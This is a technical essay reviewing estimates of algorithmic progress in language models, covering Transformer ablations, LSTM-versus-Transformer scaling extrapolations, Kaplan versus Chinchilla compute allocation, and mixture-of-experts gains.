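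Gundlach and colleagues use a car as an analogy. A Ford Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who tested each old part in a modern car would overestimate how much each new part had contributed. Such mismatches also occur in machine learning. Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, helps Transformers, yet most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers.

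If old and new parts are incompatible, removing modern parts one at a time overstates their total gain, and adding them one at a time to an old network understates it. For example, suppose a network with two modern parts needs 1 unit of compute to reach some loss, one with two old parts needs 2, and one with a mixture needs 1.8. The true gain is a factor of 2. Removing either modern part raises the compute needed by a factor of 1.8, and multiplying the two increases gives 3.24. Adding either modern part to the old network reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.11, and multiplying the two reductions gives 1.23.

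Sanderson and colleagues got results that do not fit this prediction. They added components to an old design, and the separate gains multiplied to 3.65 for the smaller network and 1.92 for the larger. The measured total gains were 3.48 and 1.80, so multiplying the separate gains slightly overstated the total. Their components differed from those in the Retro Transformer, so these results don't refute the car analogy. A direct test would add the four modern components to the Retro Transformer one at a time.

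The size of the discrepancy is also uncertain. The 1.33 figure comes from scaling laws fitted to many training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training curves instead, the Retro Transformer needed 2.7 times as much compute as the modern one, and the LSTM 5.9 times as much. The separate component gains also appear to come from individual runs, so 2.7 is the fairer figure to compare with their product, 3.55. The product is then about a third higher than the measured figure, instead of more than two and a half times as high. Using 2.7 also avoids an odd implication of 1.33, that reverting all four components requires less extra compute than reverting the placement of normalisation alone.

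Other experiments support the weaker claim that gains often overlap. Zhao and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter versions of some of their networks. QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors that attention compares, raised average accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Selective attention, which learns to give less weight to distracting tokens, raised it by 1.1 points. Using both raised it by only 1.2 points. Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline only once at this size, so an unusually poor baseline run could account for part of the overlap.

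The overlap between gains can also depend on the architecture. *OmniOpt* (2026), a comparison of optimisers, tested two changes to the Muon optimiser. In an ordinary Transformer with a billion parameters, each change alone gave a perplexity of 13.64 and the two together gave 13.58. In Gated DeltaNet, which replaces standard attention with a form that needs less compute, each change helped on its own, but their gains were no longer additive.

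### What small ablations miss

The compute needed to reach a fixed loss is a poor measure of training stability. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm and better learning-rate schedules save little compute but make training more reliable. They also found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128.

HybridNorm, one of the two significant improvements in Zhao and colleagues' study, moves part of the normalisation back to its old position, after the layer. It raised accuracy at 1.2 billion parameters, but at 3 billion all three training runs broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Different settings might have prevented this, but with those used, the larger network never reached a useful loss, so HybridNorm's compute-equivalent gain at that size is undefined. The 1.87-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured for placing normalisation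 before the layer may therefore understate its value in large networks, where it can determine whether training works at all.

A small difference in loss can also accompany a large difference in ability. Zhao and colleagues replaced the softmax in attention, which makes the weights on different tokens sum to one, with a function that weights each token independently. Validation loss rose by only 2.4%, but average accuracy fell from 48% to 32%. Most of the other changes they tested did not produce such a mismatch, so the problem mainly concerns changes to how attention weights tokens.

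A sequence of 128 tokens is only about a hundred words, so these ablations cannot measure the value of methods for handling long texts. A February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that these methods are probably very important but finds no good estimate of their effect. One of them, multi-query attention, made long texts practical by saving memory. It reduced quality somewhat, but later designs recovered most of the loss.

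Compute-equivalent gain also excludes speedups from better use of the hardware. FlashAttention cut the training time of Sanderson and colleagues' larger network from 484 to 320 minutes, but its compute-equivalent gain was 1.00. The essay argues that these savings cannot compound indefinitely, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. Much of the work on utilisation also goes into keeping it from falling as developers connect more and faster chips.

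Tests on small networks can overstate or understate a component's benefit. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimisers after careful tuning. The speedup of the best ones over AdamW fell from 1.4-fold at 100 million parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. Inventors had claimed speedups of 1.4- to 2-fold, partly because they compared their optimisers with a poorly tuned AdamW. Sparse attention, by contrast, seems to help more in larger networks, and a developer who tested it only in the smaller of Sanderson and colleagues' networks would have rejected it.

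Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates for inventions that are hard to ablate in such a small network. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better tokenisers, which split text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured factor of 7.9 gives about 76. The tokeniser estimate may be too high because, according to the essay, it seems to come from a case where a tokeniser built only for English had to process several languages.

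Even if these gains multiply in full, the total is about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated. Either their estimate is far too high, or much of the gain appears only with more than 10^15 FLOP of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues favour the second explanation, and tested it by training LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes.

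## Scaling LSTMs and Transformers side by side

Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and Transformers on the same text and compared how fast each improved with compute. Nobody has trained a standard LSTM with a 2023 budget, so this is the closest anyone has come to measuring directly what more compute would have done for LSTMs. The comparison also tests whether the compute-equivalent gain grows with scale.

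### What they trained

Gundlach and colleagues built networks in eight widths, from 32 to 256 units. The Transformers had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 11.2 million. Every network used GPT-2's tokeniser and trained on 128-token sequences from C4, a large collection of web pages. The Transformers came in two series, a modern one and the Retro Transformer from the ablation experiments, which has older versions of four components and stands in for an early Transformer.

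Each network was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice as many as in the ablations, to find the lowest loss each architecture could reach with a given amount of compute. Training a small network for too long doesn't affect this estimate, because a larger network reaches a lower loss with the same compute. Stopping too early would leave some amounts of compute without an accurate estimate.

For each architecture, they tried learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 on at least four network sizes, then searched more finely and used the trend to set the rate for all eight sizes.

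The LSTM is a plain one-layer network that takes most of its settings from the 2017 study by Melis and colleagues. The rest of its training is modern, with AdamW, a cosine learning-rate schedule, web text and no dropout. The experiment therefore measures what the Transformer architecture adds under mostly modern training. A team in 2017 would probably have got worse results from the same LSTM.

### The fitted lines

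For each architecture, Gundlach and colleagues took the record losses from 10^16 FLOP upwards and fitted

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is the irreducible loss, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for that architecture. A larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Architecture | Exponent α | Fall in reducible loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |
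| Early (Retro) Transformer | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 19% |

The two Transformers have nearly the same slope, and the LSTM's is clearly flatter. The modern Transformer's exponent agrees with *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), which found values from 0.092 to 0.106 with the same tokeniser and slightly different text. Gundlach and colleagues had no similar result to compare with the LSTM's exponent, because they found very little published work on how LSTMs scale.

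They report that the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The second figure must come from extending the LSTM's fitted line beyond its data. According to Epoch AI's review, the Transformer reaches a loss of 4.4 with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, and all the LSTM runs used less than 10^17. An LSTM that needed 29 times as much compute as the Transformer would use about 9 × 10^17 FLOP. Between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP of LSTM compute, the fitted gap grows from about 7-fold to about 14-fold.

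### Why the same lines give 365-fold and 3,600-fold

With these exponents, the modern Transformer's gain is proportional to the LSTM's compute raised to the power 0.28, so ten times as much LSTM compute raises the gain 1.9-fold. In terms of the Transformer's compute, the exponent is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39, so ten times as much Transformer compute raises the gain 2.4-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the typical compute of a leading model in 2023. The published fits give these gains at that budget:

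| Comparison | LSTM has 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Transformer has 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM and early Transformer | 234-fold | 1,400-fold |
| LSTM and modern Transformer | 365-fold | 3,600-fold |

On the fitted line, an LSTM with this budget reaches a loss of about 3.2. The modern Transformer reaches the same loss with about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, 365 times less. With the full budget, the Transformer reaches about 2.65. To match that, the LSTM would need about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the estimate for GPT-4. The gap in compute widens as loss falls. In each row, the larger gain is the smaller one raised to the ratio of the exponents. For the modern Transformer, that ratio is 1.39, and 365^1.39 is about 3,600.

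These figures are sensitive to rounding, because the published exponents have only three decimal places. If the LSTM's constant A stayed the same but its exponent were 0.0675, the 3,600-fold gain would fall to about 2,300 and the 365-fold gain to about 280. With an exponent of 0.0665, they would rise to about 5,600 and 480.

### Extrapolating to 2017 and 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 77-fold gain from the LSTM to the early Transformer at the compute typical of leading models in 2017. If compute grew 4.2-fold a year, as they assume, that compute was about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. For 2023, they give a 352-fold gain for a Transformer whose compute is divided between parameters and data as it was before the Chinchilla scaling law. That division reduces the gain by a factor of 3.7 at this scale, so a better one would give the early Transformer a gain of 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300.

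The published extrapolation of about 1,300-fold is close to the 1,400-fold in the table and far from the 234-fold, so it measures how much compute the LSTM would need to match a Transformer whose compute is fixed, which is the gain at new performance. This gain rises from 77-fold to about 1,300-fold in six years, or about 60% a year, even though the architecture stays the same.

Gundlach and colleagues include a further factor of 2.6 for modern Transformer components and mixture-of-experts designs, whose gain they treat as constant. The total gain is 352 × 3.7 × 2.6, which they report as 3,360-fold using unrounded factors. The switch from the LSTM accounts for 72% of this total on a logarithmic scale.

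The factor of 2.6 may be too low. Taken literally, the small difference between the exponents of the early and modern Transformers (0.089 and 0.093) implies that the gain from the modern components roughly doubles between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP. Forethought argues in its notes that the gain from mixture-of-experts designs also grows with compute, citing one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Gundlach and colleagues assume a 2-fold gain at every scale, and using 7 instead would raise the total to nearly 12,000-fold.

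The first version of the paper, from 2025, gave different results:

| Result | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer, at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3-fold | 7.9-fold |
| LSTM to modern Transformer, at a loss of 4.4 | 26-fold | 29-fold |
| LSTM to early Transformer, 2017 compute | 91-fold | 77-fold |
| LSTM to early Transformer, 2023 compute | 725-fold | 352-fold |
| All changes, 2023 compute | 6,930-fold | 3,360-fold |

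In the revision, the gaps at small scale grew slightly, but the extrapolated total fell by about half because the revised lines are closer to parallel. The entire change in the total comes from the 2023 estimate for the switch from the LSTM to the early Transformer, since the estimate and the total both fell by a factor of 2.06. The older total still appears in some places, including the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

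The paper's sensitivity analysis gives a much wider range for the total, from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. This range depends on which point on each line stays fixed when the slope changes, and it becomes far wider with a different choice of point.

The range is wide enough to include both Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain and one 45 times smaller. The central estimate of 3,360-fold is about 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. It excludes better datasets and tokenisers, for which Gundlach and colleagues cite gains of 3-fold and 1.6-fold respectively. Including both would raise the estimate to about 16,000-fold, close to Ho and colleagues' figure. This agreement is weak support for either estimate, because the extrapolation could easily have come out ten times higher or lower.

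*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raised a related doubt about the first version, which seemed to explain nearly all of the 22,000-fold gain even though it left out known innovations such as methods for long texts. The essay concluded that some of the estimates must be slightly wrong. The revised total leaves more room for such innovations.

The two studies also disagree about the gain from switching to the Transformer alone. Ho and colleagues estimated about sevenfold and Gundlach and colleagues 77-fold, a difference of about a factor of ten at the compute of 2017, and more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to this switch, which makes the two estimates look closer than they are.

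### Progress with compute held at 10^18 FLOP

Much of the extrapolated gain comes from growing compute budgets. Forethought puts the gain at 155-fold for a developer with a fixed budget of 10^18 FLOP, compared with 21,400-fold along the historical path of rising compute. Both figures come from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper and cover 2017 to 2025, whereas Ho and colleagues studied 2012 to 2023.

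If efficiency grows 155-fold over eight years, it doubles about every 13 months; if it grows 21,400-fold, it doubles about every 7 months. Forethought compares the 13-month doubling time with Ho and colleagues' halving time of about 8 months and concludes that holding compute fixed roughly halves the pace of progress.

This comparison is uncertain because it depends on the choice of years. The 155-fold gain is measured against an LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues describe as a generic design available in 2012. If the period starts in 2012, the gain is spread over 13 years and the doubling time is about 21 months.

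The switch to the Transformer supplies most of the gain at once, so neither doubling time describes steady progress. On the revised fits, the switch alone gives a gain of about 63-fold at 10^18 FLOP. The remaining factor is about 2.5 over eight years, a doubling time of around six years. Forethought also notes that the doubling time becomes vastly longer without the switch. The 2.5-fold remainder excludes better data, so it estimates progress in architecture and training methods only.

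The estimated gain also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues estimate only a 20-fold gain from algorithmic progress at 10^18 FLOP, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years, while Forethought's figure is 155-fold. The revised fits suggest a reason for the difference. If the LSTM is given 10^18 FLOP, the early Transformer needs about 23 times less compute to match it. Giving the Transformer 10^18 FLOP instead produces the 63-fold gain above, and multiplying that by the 2.6 for other changes gives about 160, close to Forethought's figure. So the two estimates probably describe the same experiment, with compute fixed for the LSTM in the 20-fold estimate and for the Transformer in the 155-fold one.

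### How reliable is the LSTM's line?

The LSTM's exponent depends on very little data, because the fit starts at 10^16 FLOP and the LSTM runs end below 10^17. Epoch AI objects in its review that the paper extrapolates such results by five orders of magnitude or more. Calculating the gain at new performance requires extending the LSTM's line even further, to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly nine orders of magnitude beyond its data.

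If the line is right at 10^17 FLOP but the true exponent is 0.072 instead of 0.067, the 3,600-fold gain shrinks to about 900-fold. If the exponent is 0.062, the gain grows to about 18,000-fold. Either change would alter the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP by only about 0.04. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated, from much larger experiments, that loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random seed. An error of 0.04 in the LSTM's curve is therefore quite possible.

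Epoch AI adds that the gain may grow at a different rate as scale increases, in which case a straight line would not fit. The experiment can't settle this because its networks are small and, as in the ablations, the vocabulary takes up most of their parameters. At a width of 128, the table of token embeddings has 6.4 million entries, while a single LSTM layer has only about 0.13 million weights. Nearly all the LSTM's computation goes into choosing the next token, and very little into the recurrent part the experiment is about. The recurrent part would not have more weights than the table until the width reached about 6,000. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter and compute counts because this gave cleaner trends.

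Part of the Transformer's steeper slope could also come from its growing depth. It gains a layer for every 16 units of width, going from 2 layers to 16 across the experiment, while the LSTM always has one. To check this, Gundlach and colleagues trained two-layer LSTMs at the largest and smallest sizes, and these did noticeably worse than the one-layer version. The result supports their choice at these sizes, but it is weak evidence about an LSTM with a hundred thousand times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues excluded one-layer Transformers from their compute fits because these networks departed from the trend of deeper ones.

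The 128-token sequences in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment probably help the LSTM. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on sequences of 1,024 tokens and measured the loss at each position. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start as well as the Transformers did, but they fell behind on later ones, where the model can draw on more text. Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger Transformers improved more steeply along the sequence. Longer sequences might therefore have widened the gap and made it grow faster.

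The LSTM is also at a disadvantage because its error signal travels back through only 32 tokens at a time during training, while the Transformer can learn from connections across all 128 tokens in the sequence. This limit is common for recurrent networks because it saves memory at each step, but an LSTM trained on the full sequence might do better.

Removing dropout favours the LSTM, at least compared with a historical baseline. It lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9, which on the fitted line is equivalent to about eight times as much compute. This is as large as the measured gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer at a loss of 5.3. Counting dropout as part of the LSTM's method would make the gap several times larger at this size.

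Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better LSTM settings could change the slope of the LSTM's scaling line as well as narrow its gap with the transformer. They tuned only the learning rate and took the other settings from a study of networks trained on small datasets.

The LSTM's irreducible loss is also uncertain, and tuning cannot resolve this. Gundlach and colleagues chose 1.9 because separate fits gave values near it for all three architectures. Other studies of Transformers on web text have found values from about 1.7 to 2.0. But the LSTM's losses are all well above 4, too far from 1.9 to show where its curve would level off. If it leveled off at 2.8, for example, no amount of compute would let it match the modern Transformer's extrapolated loss of 2.65, and the gain at new performance would be undefined.

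The gap at small scale remains despite these problems, and the fitted gap widens within the range of the data. But the problems make the size of the gain in 2023 very uncertain. A range from a few hundred-fold to tens of thousands-fold, similar to the one in the paper's sensitivity analysis, describes the gain better than 3,600-fold.

### Do better architectures change the exponent?

Earlier results conflict. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017) measured how error falls as the training set grows, for a broad range of models and tasks. Better architectures and optimisers lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. If the same held for training compute, the gain from the Transformer would be the same at every scale.

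The exponents for data and compute can behave differently. In the Chinchilla scaling law, splitting compute optimally between parameters and data gives a compute exponent of αβ/(α + β), or about 0.154, where α (0.34) is the exponent for parameters and β (0.28) is the exponent for data.

Suppose that an LSTM has the same data exponent but makes poorer use of extra parameters, with α equal to 0.18. Its compute exponent is then 0.11, or 71% of the Transformer's, which is close to the 72% in Gundlach and colleagues' fits. Their result can therefore be right even if Hestness and colleagues' finding also holds for LSTMs and Transformers. This example doesn't show that LSTMs make poorer use of extra parameters, but that is plausible for a network that grows wider and never deeper.

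*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compared a standard Transformer with a Transformer-LSTM hybrid on machine translation and found that the data exponent hardly changed. This is good evidence that the two designs benefit similarly from more data, but weaker evidence about pure LSTMs, because the hybrid keeps part of the Transformer.

Kaplan and colleagues' comparison covers the other half of the formula. They trained the Transformers almost until they stopped improving, then plotted the loss of LSTMs and Transformers against the number of parameters outside the embeddings. The LSTMs fell further behind later in the sequence, which fits the idea that they make poorer use of long texts. But Kaplan and colleagues give no exponent for the LSTM in their discussion of the comparison, and comparing models by parameters does not directly give the gain in compute.

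In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) also studied how LSTMs scale. Gundlach and colleagues used the paper's rule for network shape to support their choice of a single layer. The study is about speech, so its exponents cannot be carried over to text.

Some studies do find that architecture affects scaling. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2023) compared ten designs, many of them Transformer variants, and found that the best design at one scale was not always the best at another. Their scaling curves must therefore sometimes cross, which could not happen if every improvement were a constant multiplier on compute.

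Even if the standard LSTM scales worse than the Transformer, other recurrent networks may not. In Beck and colleagues' much larger experiments, described earlier, the redesigned xLSTM and the Transformer had nearly parallel curves. If the standard LSTM's slope is flatter, the cause may be particular features of its design, such as the small summary it carries from one token to the next, rather than reading text in order.

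A larger LSTM run would help settle the dispute. The fitted lines predict that the modern Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10^20 FLOP using only about 10^18. If the gap instead stopped growing at the 14-fold level it reaches at the end of the LSTM data, the Transformer would need about 7 × 10^18. This sevenfold difference would be easy to detect. The LSTM run would take a little over twice as many operations as the $73 nanochat run, but each operation would cost more because a standard LSTM has to process text one token at a time.

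## Gains from how training compute is divided

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute has to divide it between a larger network and more training text. In 2022, developers changed how they divided it, without changing the architecture. Gundlach and colleagues treat this change as a second gain that grows with compute, the first being the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best network size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, where C is training compute. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should train a network about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 Transformers for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that both should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the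 compute. As a rule of thumb, a network needs about 20 tokens per parameter.

They tested this by training a new network, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, against Gopher's 60.0%, and its perplexity on WikiText-103 was 7.16 against 7.75. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, a higher-precision copy of its parameters and a slightly different tokeniser, which may account for some of the gain.

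In a better-controlled test at 10^21 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues found that a network of 2.8 billion parameters beat one of 4.7 billion, the size they derived from the Kaplan rule. But their formula predicts a difference in loss of only about 0.02, no more than Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of the variation between random seeds. The choice of model size matters much more at larger budgets, where they had only Gopher and Chinchilla to compare.

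### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the error in Kaplan and colleagues' result. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so the learning rate had barely fallen when they measured the loss of a short run. Porian and colleagues tested this explanation and found that it accounts for little of the error. They reproduced the original result with networks of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one problem at a time.

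| Training and analysis | Exponent for network size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the original method | 0.86 |
| Counting the compute of the output layer | 0.70 |
| Shorter warm-up for small networks | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimiser tuned for each size, with no decay | 0.52 |

The three corrections that mattered all fixed problems that were worst in small networks. Leaving out the output layer, which scores every possible next token, understated compute by about 10% for the largest networks and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted for 1.6 billion tokens, more than some small networks should have been trained on in total. The batches were so large that small networks took only a few hundred training steps. Each problem distorted the results at the low end of the range and made the best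 network size seem to grow too fast with compute.

The reproduction starts at 0.86 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88, which they reduced to 0.73 by correcting for batch size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains most of the remaining gap without any training runs. It generates artificial results from the Chinchilla formula, restricts them to network sizes like Kaplan and colleagues', and leaves out embedding parameters, as they did. The fitted exponent is then close to 0.73.

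Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their scaling laws could not hold indefinitely. At around 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, the loss they predicted from compute fell below the lowest loss that their recommended amount of text would allow. They suggested that Transformers might reach their best possible performance around that point. Gopher's compute budget was already close to it.

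Problems of this kind could also distort the slope of the LSTM's scaling line, which Gundlach and colleagues fitted to networks at the small end of the range Porian and colleagues studied.

### The compute that the old rule wastes

Nobody needs to train a network to estimate the cost of the old rule, if the Chinchilla formula is correct. Gundlach and colleagues use its published constants, including the irreducible loss of 1.69. They take the Kaplan rule for parameters (N) and tokens (D) to be

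N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

and substitute these values into the formula to get the loss L that a developer following the rule would reach. With the best division of compute, the same loss takes only

C′ = 5.4 × 10^19/(L − 1.69)^6.5

The wasted factor is C/C′. The table gives it for three budgets, along with the parameters and tokens under each rule.

| Budget (FLOP) | Kaplan rule | Best division under the formula | Wasted factor |
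|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.64 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 5.8 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 3.7 |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18 |

The middle row is the budget that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of 2023. Near 10^19 FLOP, the two rules almost agree and the factor is about 1.0. For very large budgets, they also give an approximation, 6.13 × 10^−12 × C^0.508, but it ignores the error from finite network size and yields only 9.5 at 10^24 FLOP.

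Although the exponents in the loss formula are fixed, the gain factor grows with scale because the Kaplan rule adds text too slowly. Under that rule, the error from finite network size falls as C^−0.25, while the error from finite text falls only as C^−0.08 and soon makes up most of the total. With the best division of compute, both fall as C^−0.15.

These factors measure the compute saved when matching the performance reached under the old rule. To match the new performance, that of a well-divided budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a developer following the Kaplan rule would need about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or seven times as much. Gundlach and colleagues combine the 3.7-fold gain, measured at old performance, with a 352-fold gain from LSTM to Transformer, measured at new performance. Using 7 instead of 3.7, so that both gains are measured at new performance, would leave their total unchanged but reduce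 the share due to the architecture from 352-fold to about 190-fold.

The result depends on how one reads the Kaplan rule. At 10^21 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' version gives 7.7 billion parameters, but Hoffmann and colleagues derived 4.68 billion from Kaplan and colleagues' paper. The difference probably comes from the definition of compute. Kaplan and colleagues stated their rule for the minimum compute needed with very small batches, which is half the actual compute at the batch size they recommended. Halving the budget before applying the rule gives exactly 4.68 billion. On this reading, the wasted factor is 2.2 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 9 at 10^24.

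Doubts about the formula itself seem less serious near the optimum. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the formula's main results hold despite sizeable errors in the underlying parameter counts. The published constants favour more than 20 tokens per parameter, but using exactly 20 would only reduce the factor of 3.7 to 3.3. The calculation also depends on the formula's accuracy for oversized networks trained on too little text, which is less certain. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival formula that extrapolates better in most of its tests. In one set of runs, the rival formula's errors for networks larger than those used to fit it were about a third of the Chinchilla formula's.

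### Did developers follow the rule?

The factor of 3.7 measures historical progress only if developers divided their compute as Kaplan and colleagues recommended. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows what rule the developers used. The sizes of a few large models are public, so the same formula can estimate how much compute their developers wasted.

| Model | Actual parameters and tokens | Kaplan rule at the same budget | Waste as trained | Waste under the rule |
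|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion, 300 billion | 510 billion, 100 billion | 3.0-fold | 11-fold |
| Gopher | 280 billion, 300 billion | 720 billion, 115 billion | 3.9-fold | 13-fold |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion, 270 billion | 1.1 trillion, 130 billion | 6.3-fold | 16-fold |

All three were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, but by much less than the rule implies. Kaplan and colleagues had themselves said that hardware constraints usually lead researchers to train smaller networks for longer than is most efficient.

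At smaller budgets, developers may have wasted almost no compute. Hoffmann and colleagues note that many large models of the time trained on about 300 billion tokens. A developer who used that many tokens with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would have trained a network of about 7 billion parameters, which is within 2% of the best possible efficiency under the formula. The 3.7-fold gain at this budget assumes that developers followed the written rule, so perhaps few of them saved that much.

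Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a smaller gain, from 1.75-fold for models the size of GPT-2 to 4-fold for PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. They compared the lowest loss under Kaplan and colleagues' own loss formula with the lowest loss under Chinchilla's. This method is weaker because the two formulas were fitted to different text and tokenisers, which accounts for part of the difference between them. Their upper figure is still close to what the Chinchilla formula gives for PaLM's actual training run. PaLM was trained on 1.44 tokens per parameter, which by that formula took about 3.6 times the compute needed for the same loss.

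Ho and colleagues took PaLM's ratio and GPT-3's 1.7 tokens per parameter as evidence that developers followed the Kaplan rule closely. Gundlach and colleagues' version of the rule gives only about 0.2 tokens per parameter at GPT-3's training compute, so the two groups disagree about what the rule recommends. For the largest models before 2022, the evidence better supports a gain of 3- to 6-fold than one above 10-fold.

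Developers have since deliberately given up some of this gain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they now train small networks on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small network takes less compute to run. Under the Chinchilla formula, training a network a quarter of the best size at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP uses about 1.8 times as much compute as an optimally sized network would need to reach the same loss, but each token it later generates takes a quarter as much compute. In a progress model that counts only training compute, this sensible choice would appear as a loss of efficiency.

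### Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary, or dense, Transformer uses every parameter to process every token, so a larger network always uses more compute per token. A mixture-of-experts model can grow without a matching increase in compute per token, because some of its layers contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them.

Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2-fold gain for these models, based on five earlier studies. One found a gain slightly under 2-fold, and another found a substantially smaller gain. A third found a larger gain but did not compare the models at equal compute.

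Later scaling studies give very different figures. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a mixture-of-experts model can match a dense model trained with 10^20 FLOP while using 40% less compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold. Forethought cites larger gains of 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP from *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) and over 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP from *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). Both gains keep rising with compute.

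Differences in expert design probably explain much of the disagreement. The study with the 1.7-fold gain uses full-sized experts. The other two split each expert into many smaller ones, which gives the router more combinations to choose from. The 7-fold prediction is for a design with very fine experts that activates only 3.1% of them for each token. The 1.7-fold and 7-fold figures are gains for different inventions, so it would be a mistake to join them into one curve. Expert design does not obviously explain why the estimate at 10^20 FLOP is almost three times the one at 10^22. Forethought says it is uncertain which of the two growth rates is right.

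The 7-fold figure has the most direct support. The model developers trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. However, this is only one pair of models, and the mixture-of-experts model needs almost three times as much memory for its parameters.

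The way Clark and colleagues divided training compute in a 2022 study may have hidden a gain from adding experts that grows with scale. According to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), they found that the benefit of adding experts diminishes as models grow. But they trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which left the large networks with too little text to benefit much from extra parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that this may have understated the benefit of adding experts.

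How the gain changes with the compute budget may also depend on whether the developer keeps the number of experts fixed. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) finds theoretical conditions under which adding experts mainly lowers the loss curve without making it steeper. Under these conditions, the gain over a dense model would stay roughly constant with a fixed number of experts. It would rise if the developer added experts as the budget grew, because the added experts would lower the curve further.

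A 2-fold gain is still a defensible estimate for progress up to 2023, when Gundlach and colleagues' study ends, because most of the work on finer experts dates from 2024 onwards. The estimate is probably too low for later years.

### The same models can improve by 63% a year or not at all

The series of models that improves by 63% a year against an LSTM, and not at all against a dense Transformer, consists of mixture-of-experts models of one fixed design. Gundlach and colleagues assume that their compute grows about fourfold each year. (The exponents in the revised paper imply nearly 75% instead of 63%, but the argument does not depend on the exact figure.)

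Both rates are correct, because the gain over an LSTM is the product of two factors. The first is the gain of the mixture-of-experts design over a dense Transformer, which stays at 2. The second is the gain of the dense Transformer over the LSTM, which rises as the models get larger. All of the 63% comes from the second factor, which compares two designs that existed before the series began.

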